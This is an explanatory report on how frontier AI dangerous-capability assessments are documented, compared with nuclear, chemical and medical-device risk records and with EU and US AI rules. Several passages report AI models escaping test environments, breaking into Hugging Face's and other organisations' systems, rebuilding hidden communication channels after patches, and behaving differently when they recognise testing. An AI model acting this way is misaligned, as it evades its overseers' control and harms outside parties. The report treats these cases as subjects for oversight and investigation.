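# Documentation standards for frontier AI dangerous-capability assessments

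## Dangerous-capability assessments and who relies on their records

A dangerous-capability assessment is a judgement, based on tests and other evidence, of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could contribute to severe harm, such as a large cyberattack or the release of a pathogen. Developers make these assessments mainly for their most advanced general-purpose systems, known as frontier models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives an early definition of frontier models as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" is deliberate, because a developer has to start assessing a model before anyone knows what it can do.

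The record of an assessment is everything the developer keeps about it, published or not, including data, code, results and the reasons for the decision. The public sees at most a model report, often called a "system card" or "model card". Nuclear power has formal rules for what a risk record must contain, and legislators have begun to write reporting requirements for AI.

### How a frontier model comes about

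The developer first collects and filters an enormous quantity of text, images and other material. During pre-training, a computer then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until the model becomes good at a simple task such as predicting the next word. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

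In post-training, the developer makes the base model useful by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding it for good answers, usually alternating between training and testing until the results are satisfactory. During this process, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while they answer, so a checkpoint from early in post-training may be much weaker than the model customers eventually get.

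Customers also get more than a model, because the developer adds content filters, web access, memory and "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan and use tools over many steps. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with such components. To release a system, the developer can offer access through a website or programming interface, or publish the weights for anyone to download. After release the developer keeps updating the system, often by further training that does not repeat the expensive first stage.

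A developer might test a checkpoint, then train the model further and release it with different tools. The score in the model report would then describe a system that no customer used. The difference may be trivial, but readers can judge that only if the record identifies the checkpoint and the tools.

### From a threat to a decision

An assessment begins with a threat, which consists of an actor, a harm, and an obstacle currently in the actor's way. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, emphasizes the obstacle and treats an impressive skill as dangerous only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment does not supply centrifuges, so it leaves an ordinary user about as far from a bomb as before, but a state that already has the industrial plant might gain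 from it. The same test result can therefore support different conclusions for different actors, and readers can't tell which conclusion applies if the record doesn't name the actor.

Evaluations come next. An evaluation is a single test or study that supplies evidence, and developers rely on four main kinds:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that the evaluator puts to every model in the same way and scores by the same rule.
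- In expert red-teaming, specialists try to draw harmful help out of a model and change their approach as they go, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes from benchmarking partly by its focus on whether safeguards hold up against an adversary.
- In a controlled study of human performance, or uplift study, some participants attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without.
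- In an agent task, the model receives tools such as a web browser or a command line and works through a job of many steps by itself.

Only uplift studies directly measure what a model adds to a person's abilities. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety research relies too heavily on static benchmarks and red-teaming, and that the central measure should be how much a model increases a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. The argument is reasonable, but the measured increase still depends on which task the participants attempt. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also describes a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, which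 found no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure. Writing a protocol is a different task from carrying one out, and a null result for mid-2025 models is weak evidence about later models.

Readers also need the internet group's actual results (the baseline), because an odds ratio such as 4.7 doesn't by itself show whether the practical change was large or small. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the baseline were a hypothetical 20% success rate, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% with the model. If it were a hypothetical 1%, the rate with the model would be about 4.5%.

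The developer then compares the evidence with a threshold. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage severe risks. Most of these contain if-then commitments, under which the company will apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability. OpenAI's framework, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises it, calls a capability "High" if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. These thresholds are defined in words, and frameworks of this kind typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike those used in aviation and nuclear power. Somebody therefore has to judge whether a set of scores shows that a model "could amplify" existing pathways to severe harm.

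That judgement informs a decision to release the model, release it with extra safeguards, or hold it back. Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the assessment results should determine this choice, and that developers should repeat the assessment when significant new information appears. In practice, the decision often depends on whether testing can rule out a dangerous capability. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Concluding that a model cannot give such help is harder, because a red team that finds nothing may have had too little time, too little access or the wrong instructions, and some models now recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. The strength of a negative finding depends on how thoroughly testers tried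 to draw out the capability (the elicitation), so the record should describe that effort.

### Probabilistic risk assessment and the safety case

Nuclear engineers face a related problem. Severe reactor accidents are too rare for past accidents to show how likely one is, so engineers estimate the likelihood from the parts of the plant, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* reduces the method to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

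An event tree lays out the answers as a branching sequence. Suppose that a plant loses its outside electricity supply. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, use 0.05 times a year as an example frequency for this event, an average of once in 20 years. Now add two invented figures. The emergency generators fail to start in 1 case out of 100, and when they fail, the operators do not restore power in time in 1 case out of 10. The frequency of the accident is the product:

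0.05 per year × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00005 per year

| Outside power | Emergency generators | Power back in time? | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Start | Not needed | Safe | 0.0495 |
| Lost | Fail | Yes | Safe | 0.00045 |
| Lost | Fail | No | Core damage | 0.00005 |

The last row corresponds to an average of one accident in 20,000 years of operation. A full PRA may contain thousands or millions of such sequences, and the analyst adds up all those that end in core damage to obtain a total for the plant. The total is not a prediction, and it is often less useful than seeing which sequences contribute most to it. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first comprehensive PRA of a nuclear plant, showed that a small pipe break could contribute more to overall risk than the large break that designers had treated as the main case. Anyone who doubts such a finding can dispute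 the number assigned to a specific branch.

Multiplying the probabilities depends on two conditions that are important for AI. Each probability must take account of earlier events in the sequence, and the process behind the events must stay the same over the period of the estimate. Siu and colleagues concede that the second condition fails over many years, because operators modify their plants, and they treat the model as describing the plant at one point in time. They object similarly to estimating risk from worldwide accident statistics, since this assumes that all the plants are identical and run under the same conditions. Applying one AI model's test results to the next relies on much the same assumption.

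Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that a neural network can't be broken down into parts with known failure rates, as a power plant can be into pumps, valves and generators. This makes probabilistic risk assessment harder to apply to AI, but they still think it is worth adapting, with rough bands (orders of magnitude, for example) in place of precise probabilities and with every assumption written down. They criticize current AI assessments for often leaving critical assumptions undocumented, so that nobody can verify the scope of a safety claim.

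A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) produces estimates, whereas a safety case divides a main claim, such as "this model does not give novices meaningful help with pathogens", into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. That evidence can include a PRA. Safety cases suit AI in one respect, because they can be made without failure rates that nobody has, but readers must then weigh the reasoning as well as the data.

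### Who uses the record

An assessment has readers long after the decision it was made for, and they want different things from it.

The analyst who must update the assessment next year relies on its records, and may never have met the people who made it. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the Reactor Safety Study could include only a cursory analysis of what the fire meant for risk. Later analysts built detailed fire models and used them in studies of the Zion and Indian Point plants. Work like this is far easier when the earlier record shows which accidents the model covers and where its numbers come from. Similarly, an analyst who inherits the assessment of M1 needs its questions, prompts, scoring rules and code.

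Peer reviewers have to find mistakes. Siu and colleagues count openness among the main strengths of a well-documented PRA, meaning that a reviewer can trace how inputs become outputs, identify the important assumptions, and see what would change under different ones. Outside reviewers of AI models usually have much less information. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) treats the published report as a source of information about a developer's methods that helps build public trust and makes third-party review possible. It compares what three developers included and left out. Someone who reads only the published report can detect little besides such omissions.

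Regulators use assessment records to make their own decisions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to direct inspections towards the most important systems and to judge how serious an equipment failure is. In 1985, it drew on the operators' own PRAs when it allowed the Indian Point nuclear plants to keep running. AI regulators would presumably want to compare companies' claims, but policymakers still have limited access to information about how developers test their models.

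The executive who decides on release will probably read only a few pages, so the analysts have to state there what their conclusion rests on and how sure they are. Some companies tie the level of approval to the level of risk. Under NVIDIA's framework, the engineering teams document the results for the lowest-risk models, while a model with the highest risk score needs a detailed assessment and the approval of an independent committee. After federal auditors examined how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had handled a deteriorating reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant, the commission introduced a procedure for documenting urgent decisions, including decisions to shut a plant down, so that the factors behind each decision and their uncertainties would be visible.

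Investigators also rely on assessment records after an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS cites a timeline in which models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks earlier. According to that timeline, OpenAI noticed after an outage, patched the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but the agents rebuilt their communication channel within days. Investigators of such a case have to establish what the company knew, when it knew it, and why it thought it was safe to continue. They can establish this from notes made at the time, but a report written afterwards is a poor substitute.

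A record serves these uses if a competent person who did not take part in the assessment, and cannot ask those who did, can follow it, check it, and update it. The executive and the investigator depend most on following the reasoning. The reviewer and the regulator have to check it against the evidence, and next year's analyst has to change one part and rework the rest.

A record can meet some of its readers' needs but not others. A clear model report can't be checked if it omits the underlying data. An archive of raw transcripts can be checked, but it is hard to follow without an explanation. If a record contains final scores but not the code that produced them, the next analyst has nothing to update. A record can meet these needs without being published. Some details of a biological test could help an attacker, so a developer might reasonably show them only to a vetted reviewer.

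The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on the third test. A reactor keeps its basic design for decades, while an AI developer may replace its leading model within weeks and alter it before then. The weights of most present systems change only when the developer changes them, and the developer can log those changes. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty for these systems when they liken assessing AI to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". But users also find new prompts and attach new tools, which can make a model more capable without changing its weights. And if an independent review takes three months but the model is replaced six weeks after release, the reviewers' report will describe a system that most customers have stopped using.

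## What nuclear and other hazardous industries must put on record

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) settled long ago how much of a risk assessment an operator should write down. The standard is in *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), usually cited as Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3. It applies to light-water reactors, the type that generates all US commercial nuclear power. The guide sets out when the NRC can rely on an operator's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) without redoing it, and good documentation is one of the conditions. Chemical companies and medical device makers follow different rules, which require less calculation but in some respects more follow-up.

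### The nuclear documentation test

The test itself (position C.1.2.12 of the guide) fills one paragraph and a short table. An operator's documentation must let someone else reproduce the results easily and see why they are justified. For that purpose the operator has to:

- give references for its sources of information and keep the sources retrievable
- describe the method behind each part of the work, either by setting down what the analysts actually did or by pointing to an existing methodology document
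- record assumptions together with their justification, so that a reader understands the context of each
- identify uncertainties, both in the numbers and in the choice of model, and assess their effect on the results
- keep interim results as well as final ones, in enough detail to trace and defend the final figures
- describe any walkdown, in which engineers go through the plant to check that the model matches the equipment
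- provide enough detail for independent peer reviewers to do their work.

In the earlier example of an invented plant that loses outside power, the core-damage frequency is 0.00005 per year. If the operator keeps only that figure, a reader can't tell which input to question. Keeping the three inputs as well lets the reader reproduce the figure by multiplying them.

The result still isn't justified, because the operators' failure rate of 1 in 10 might come from timed drills at this plant, a general study of control-room errors, or one engineer's guess. The product is the same in each case, so the reader needs the rate's source and the reasoning behind it to judge how far to trust the result.

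The NRC counts something as a source of model uncertainty when experts have no consensus approach to it, and it gives the choice of data source and the modelling of human error as examples. Two competent analysts can differ on such a point. Suppose that a second model of human error puts the operators' failure rate at 3 in 10. The frequency becomes:

0.05 per year × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.00015 per year

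If the operator needs to show that this sequence stays below 0.0001 per year, the choice between the two models determines whether it passes, and the record has to identify that choice as a key assumption. It wouldn't be key if the limit were 0.001 per year, because the sequence would pass under either model. Whether an assumption is key therefore depends on the decision being made, so an operator that reuses an old PRA for a new purpose has to review the assumptions again.

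The test is vague in places, because the NRC prescribes no format or length here and doesn't define "easily." In effect, the documentation is good enough if a qualified reviewer can work from it, which is sensible but hard to judge before the review. Most of the precise content comes from an industry standard.

### Law, guidance and standard

The legal duty is narrower than the guide. Under federal regulation 10 CFR 50.71(h), a company with a combined licence, which covers both building and operating a reactor, must develop a PRA, maintain it, and upgrade it every four years until the plant permanently stops operating. Its licence application must also describe the PRA and its results, but need not include the full PRA.

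This duty doesn't extend to reactors with older licences, issued in two steps under Part 50 of the regulations, which nearly all US reactors have. NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022), a proposed fourth revision of the guide, reflected a plan to include them. The staff released the draft for a committee meeting and warned that it did not represent the agency's official position. Revision 3 remains the guidance.

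Operators of older plants have another reason to write a PRA. They can use its results to support requests to the NRC, such as to change an inspection programme or keep a safety system out of service for longer during repairs. If the PRA follows the guide, the NRC's reviewers can skip an in-depth review of the whole model and concentrate on the key assumptions and any weaknesses that peer reviewers found.

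The guide isn't binding, and the NRC will accept other approaches that give a sufficient basis for its findings. But an operator that departs from the endorsed standard must show either that its own approach is equivalent or that the departure leaves the significant accident sequences unchanged, so following the guide is usually less work.

The standard comes from two professional bodies, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS). It calls its provisions "requirements", and the NRC uses the same word but warns that it creates no legal obligation. The standard still affects legal obligations in two cases. First, a combined-licence holder's PRA must cover the accident causes and operating modes for which NRC-endorsed standards exist. Second, when the NRC amends a licence so that an operator can make certain decisions from its PRA without seeking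 further approval, the amendment generally includes a process for keeping the PRA matched to the plant. An operator can decline the whole arrangement, but parts of it become legally binding if the operator accepts.

### Inside the ASME/ANS standard

The current edition is ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024). A Level 1 PRA estimates how often the reactor core would suffer damage. The standard also covers only the part of Level 2 needed to estimate how often a large quantity of radioactive material would escape before people nearby could be protected. The joint committee behind the standard has more than 200 participants, including employees of reactor makers, power companies and the NRC.

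The societies revise the standard faster than the regulator endorses the revisions. Revision 3 of the guide endorses the 2009 edition, with exceptions and clarifications. But the societies replaced that edition in 2022 and reissued the new one with small changes in 2024. A careful record therefore names the edition the analysts followed.

Each high-level requirement sets out the objective of one part of the analysis in general terms, and its supporting requirements specify the minimum needed to achieve that objective. A reviewer decides whether the operator has met the high-level requirement by checking the supporting ones. ASME's training material (2013) explains that the requirements define what a technically acceptable PRA must contain, but not how to perform it. Two plants can use different models of human error and both comply, which is a large part of why each has to document its method.

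The standard also has capability categories, because analysts can meet the same requirement more or less thoroughly. The categories depend on how closely the PRA models the plant's design and operation, how far it uses the plant's own data instead of generic data, and how realistically it represents the plant's response. For the invented plant, using the test history of its own emergency generators would be more demanding than using a general industry failure rate. Category I is the minimum. Category II corresponds to current good practice, and the NRC expects it to suffice for most uses. ASME removed a third category in 2022, reasoning that a standard for minimum requirements need not codify anything beyond Category II.

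A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) that follows good practice can still be inadequate for a particular decision. The NRC gives the example of pipe failures, which analysts do not normally include in a base PRA. An operator that wants to change its pipe inspection programme has to include them, because otherwise the model couldn't show any effect of the change. Categories therefore apply to individual requirements for a particular use, and a single grade for the whole PRA would hide its weak parts.

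Deciding whether an operator has met a requirement also takes judgement, because analysts may apply a single requirement to hundreds of components. The NRC treats a requirement as met if the analysts satisfied it in most instances and the exceptions are isolated mistakes. It treats the requirement as not met if the failure is systematic, for example if the analysts never defined the boundaries between components. In both cases the operator must correct each error or show that it is irrelevant to the decision, and document having done so.

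Each part of the analysis has its own documentation requirements, with a recurring instruction that analysts must document their work "in a manner that facilitates PRA applications, upgrades, and peer review". An application here is the use of the PRA in a decision. The ASME training material contains a separate documentation map for each of eight parts of the analysis of accidents that begin inside the plant, including the choice of starting events, the failure data and the final calculation, so a summary at the end can't compensate for a missing account of how the analysts chose their failure data.

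The only hazards that the ASME nuclear standard explicitly excludes are accidents caused by deliberate threats such as sabotage and terrorism. This exclusion matters a lot for any comparison with AI, because an assessment of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is mostly about people who intend harm. The standard is a good precedent for documenting how a system responds when equipment fails or operators make mistakes, but it offers very little on how to document an attacker's skill, resources or persistence.

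### What the operator keeps and what the regulator receives

The NRC divides PRA documentation into an archive, which the operator keeps available for audit or inspection, and a submission, which the operator sends with a request for approval.

| Subject | Operator's archive | Submission to the NRC |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | Documentation of the PRA, with a history of its maintenance and upgrades | Permanent plant changes not yet in the model, and why they do not affect the result |
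| The standard | The reason why each requirement counts as met | Confirmation that the relevant parts meet the standard, with a justification for any exception |
| The calculation | Methods, changes to the model for this decision, detailed calculations and results | A summary of the method and the results |
| Assumptions | Assumptions throughout the PRA, with their justification | The key assumptions for this decision, with the peer reviewers' assessment of them |
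| Peer review | All results, and how the operator resolved them | The findings that bear on this decision, and how the operator resolved them |

The submission is usefully selective because the operator has to report what is missing or disputed, including the parts of the PRA that reach a lower capability category than the decision calls for. If the operator considers one of these exceptions unimportant, the NRC expects it to support that claim with a sensitivity study, in which analysts rerun the calculation under a different assumption and show that the accident sequences that matter for the decision do not get worse.

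A short submission is acceptable only because an archive supports it. The NRC can ask for archived documents while reviewing a request, and it expects them to be legible, retrievable and detailed enough for its staff to understand the basis of the results. Suppose the developer of M1, a fictional AI model, sent a regulator a clear summary of its tests but had kept no transcripts, scoring records or notes on why it chose those tests. The summary might look much like a nuclear submission, but the regulator would have no archive to consult.

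The NRC has already authorised the operator to make some decisions itself, so the operator sends nothing in advance. An inspector can reconstruct these decisions only from the archive.

### Whether the rule changes of 2025 and 2026 altered this

In May 2025 an executive order directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The changes so far have left the documentation test in place. In November 2025 the NRC's web page *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* still listed Revision 3 as the guidance on whether a PRA is acceptable.

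The largest change is still a proposal. On 1 July 2026 the commission issued 17 measures in a single 553-page document, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The summary in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* lists no change to PRA documentation among the major provisions, but it does list the removal of some record-keeping after a licence renewal and an optional, shorter set of quality-assurance criteria. The NRC's chairman told POWER that he expected the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

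Two other parts of the proposal could matter more for records, although neither is about documentation. Operators may already make some changes to a plant without prior approval if the increase in risk is no more than minimal, and the NRC would let them use numerical risk results to show this. It would also let them change some methods of analysis without NRC review if they have an acceptable programme for checking their models. Both measures would leave more decisions to operators, so inspectors would rely more on operators' archives and less on their submissions.

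New designs already have a licensing route that relies more on PRA. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, describes this voluntary framework, Part 53, which the NRC affirmed on 25 March 2026. PRA is largely complementary under the older rules, but under Part 53 it is central to classifying equipment by its importance to safety and to planning for emergencies and security. A gap in a Part 53 PRA's documentation would therefore affect more decisions.

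Regulatory Guide 1.200 has a counterpart for reactors that are not cooled by ordinary water, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (NRC, 2026). The NRC first issued it for trial use in March 2022 and reissued it for another trial, with minimal changes, in August 2026. The new trial will run for three years after the comment period, and the NRC does not treat the text as its final position. By the end of that trial, engineers will have used provisional guidance for more than seven years.

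A final Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule allows applicants for commercial reactor licences to reuse analyses and test data from Department of Energy and Department of Defense reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports the agency's assurance that the underlying requirements stay the same, along with an objection that some of the data might be classified. The objection has some force, because an outside reader can't retrieve a classified test even when the applicant cites it correctly.

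The other rule, published on 3 November 2026, covers contested licence hearings. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* reports that the NRC no longer requires its staff to disclose a hearing file and has narrowed what other participants must disclose. The rule applies to proceedings announced on or after 3 December 2026. It doesn't change what an operator has to write, but opponents of a licence may have to search harder for those records.

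### Chemical plants and medical devices

Most hazardous industries manage without a full PRA. Their rules show how much of the nuclear test depends on having numbers.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers that handle large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals to have a team carry out a process hazard analysis, a structured search for what could go wrong (29 CFR 1910.119). In a common method, the team goes through the plant section by section and considers what would happen if flow, pressure or temperature departed from the design. The analysis must cover the hazards, earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic, the controls and the consequences if they fail, the siting of the facility, and human factors. The effects on workers need only a qualitative evaluation, so the employer needn't calculate accident frequencies.

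OSHA is stricter about what the employer does after the analysis. The employer must resolve the team's recommendations promptly, document each resolution, write a schedule for the remaining work, and tell affected workers about it. A team must update and revalidate the analysis at least every five years. The employer must keep the analyses, updates and documented resolutions for the life of the process.

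The employer does not routinely file the analysis with OSHA, but inspectors can ask for it, and employees and their representatives have a right to see it. The employer cannot use trade secrecy to withhold information from the people who carry out the analysis, although it may ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Outside testers of AI models face a similar problem in getting access to information.

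In Great Britain, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) cover sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Operators of upper-tier sites, which hold the largest quantities, must send a safety report to the competent authority, usually the Health and Safety Executive acting with an environmental regulator. The report describes the site, its surroundings, its safety management, the possible major accidents and their consequences, and the measures that prevent or limit them. For each accident scenario, the operator gives either its probability or the conditions under which it could occur. The second option accommodates operators who lack failure data, and AI developers would need something similar.

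The operator also has to demonstrate that it has taken the necessary measures, not just list hazards and safeguards, so a safety report works much like a safety case. The authority examines the report and sends the operator its conclusions, and it must prohibit operation if the measures are seriously deficient. A new site can't start up until its operator has received those conclusions. COMAH relies more on renewal than on a fixed storage period. Operators must review the report at least every five years, and earlier after a major accident or when new facts or technical knowledge justify it.

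ISO 14971, an international standard last revised in 2019, sets out how manufacturers should manage the risks of medical devices. It is voluntary, but regulators in many countries recognise it. The manufacturer keeps a risk management file for each device or family of devices. A reader must be able to trace every identified hazard through the analysis of its risk, the judgement of whether the risk is acceptable, the control measures and the check that they work, and the evaluation of any remaining risk. The file can refer to documents held elsewhere if the manufacturer can assemble them in reasonable time.

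ISO 14971 also covers hazards whose probability nobody can estimate, as is common with software faults. For these, the manufacturer lists the possible consequences and bases its evaluation and controls on them. In its risk management plan, it must decide in advance how it will judge whether such risks are acceptable. Setting the criterion first helps because a company with a finished product has a strong incentive to find the remaining risk tolerable.

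The manufacturer keeps the risk management file, and regulators or auditors see it when they assess the device or inspect the company. ISO 14971 doesn't set a storage period, but European Union law requires manufacturers to keep the technical documentation, including the risk management material, for at least 10 years after the last device goes on the market, or 15 years for implants.

These periods reflect how long each hazard lasts. A chemical process that has shut down can no longer explode, so OSHA can reasonably let the duty end with the process. An implant remains in the patient long after its maker stops selling it. An AI model with published weights resembles the implant, because people can keep running their copies after the developer withdraws it. If the developer could delete its assessment on the day of withdrawal, investigators of a later incident could not consult it.

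All four regimes require a connected account of the system, the ways it could cause harm, and what the responsible company did about them. Only the nuclear regime tests documentation by whether an outsider could recalculate a numerical result, and only it builds independent peer review into the standard itself.

| Common duty | US nuclear PRA | US process hazard analysis | COMAH safety report | ISO 14971 file |
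|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the system | The plant as built and operated | Written information on chemicals, technology and equipment | The site, its installations and surroundings | The device and its intended use |
| Explain how harm could arise | Accident sequences with frequencies | Process hazards and relevant past incidents | Major accident scenarios, with probabilities or conditions | Hazards and the situations in which they could injure someone |
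| Identify the safeguards | Equipment and operator actions that prevent core damage or limit a release | Controls, and the consequences if they fail | Measures to prevent accidents and limit their effects | Control measures for risks that need reducing |
| Show what the company did about problems | Resolution of peer-review findings | Resolution of each recommendation, with a schedule | Demonstration that the necessary measures are in place | Checks that controls work, and evaluation of the remaining risk |
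| Keep the account current | Updates as the plant changes; upgrades every four years under a combined licence | Revalidation at least every five years | Review at least every five years, or earlier if new facts justify it | Continuing review of information from production and use |
| Let outsiders examine it | Submission to the NRC, with the archive open to audit | Access for employees and OSHA inspectors | Report sent to the competent authority | Access for auditors and regulators under medical device law |

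## What AI developers must put on record

By December 2026, two sets of public rules on severe AI risks were in force. In the European Union, the AI Act applies to the most capable models, and a voluntary code describes one way to comply with it. In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois' SB 315 begin in 2028. The European code calls for far more detail than the state laws, but only the regulator sees most of it, while companies must publish most of what the state laws require.

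### The Model Report under the EU Code

The code's chapter on safety and security covers models with "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. The AI Act presumes a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed the duties would fall on about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

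A company that signs the code promises to write a Safety and Security Model Report for each such model and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, lists what the report must contain:

- a description of the model, its training, its expected uses and the versions on the market, with the principles and standing instructions it is meant to follow
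- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company decided to proceed
- the results of the risk analysis, including risk estimates and the assumptions about how people will use the model
- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation, the resources testers had and, where applicable, human baselines
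- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safeguards and their limitations, and the measures that protect the model from theft
- available reports from outside evaluators, or the reasons for having used none
- a high-level account of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

The duty to list the conditions under which the justification would fail is similar to the idea of a key assumption in nuclear safety. If a developer accepts a risk partly because the model has no access to certain software, the developer should state this in the report. When someone later connects that software, the developer has to update the report, and readers can see which part of the argument no longer holds.

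The random samples let the AI Office check a developer's interpretation of its own results, but five samples can easily miss dangerous answers. If 1 in 20 of a model's answers gave seriously dangerous help, five random answers would include at least one only about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the developer must also supply any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

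The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer if it promptly sends an interim report with its justification. Companies must send updated reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Exceptions include when the model hasn't changed or when a more capable one will replace it within a month. Each update includes a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why.

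Commitment 10 of the code requires the company to keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, and of the systems it is built into, for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market. The company must also keep track of its key decisions and its reasons for choosing particular methods, but it need not compile these until the AI Office asks. This saves work but makes the record less reliable if staff have to reconstruct their reasons months later.

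The list of documents in Commitment 10 doesn't mention raw transcripts or scoring code. Elsewhere, the chapter gives securely releasing evaluation data and code to the AI Office as one way to show that results are reproducible, so a developer can choose another. The public may see much less, because a developer has to publish a summary of its Model Report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

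### The law behind the Code

Signing the code is voluntary, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. The binding duties are in Article 55 of the act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A company that does not sign the code has the same duties and must show another adequate way of meeting them.

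A signatory that supplied four samples instead of five would therefore not break the law by that alone, but it would find it harder to use the code as proof of compliance. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaching the act itself.

The Commission has had powers to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can use them to require a provider to produce documents and any further information needed to demonstrate compliance. The AI Office's request must state a deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model.

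The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

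OpenAI and Anthropic have attracted the most attention, because models from both companies broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent them formal requests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings to open in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

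Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes their objection that the act applies to models on the market, not to those still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the act could also cover the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

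Both companies signed the code, which calls for risk assessment throughout development, including before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the scope of the act, so signing it doesn't resolve the objection. If the objection succeeds, the AI Office may have no right to the records of a test that went wrong unless the developer later sells that model.

### California, New York and Illinois

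The three state laws use the same basic template. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

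AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI policy documents, describes three regular documents. The first is a frontier AI framework, which a large developer must publish and follow. It covers the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and security. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

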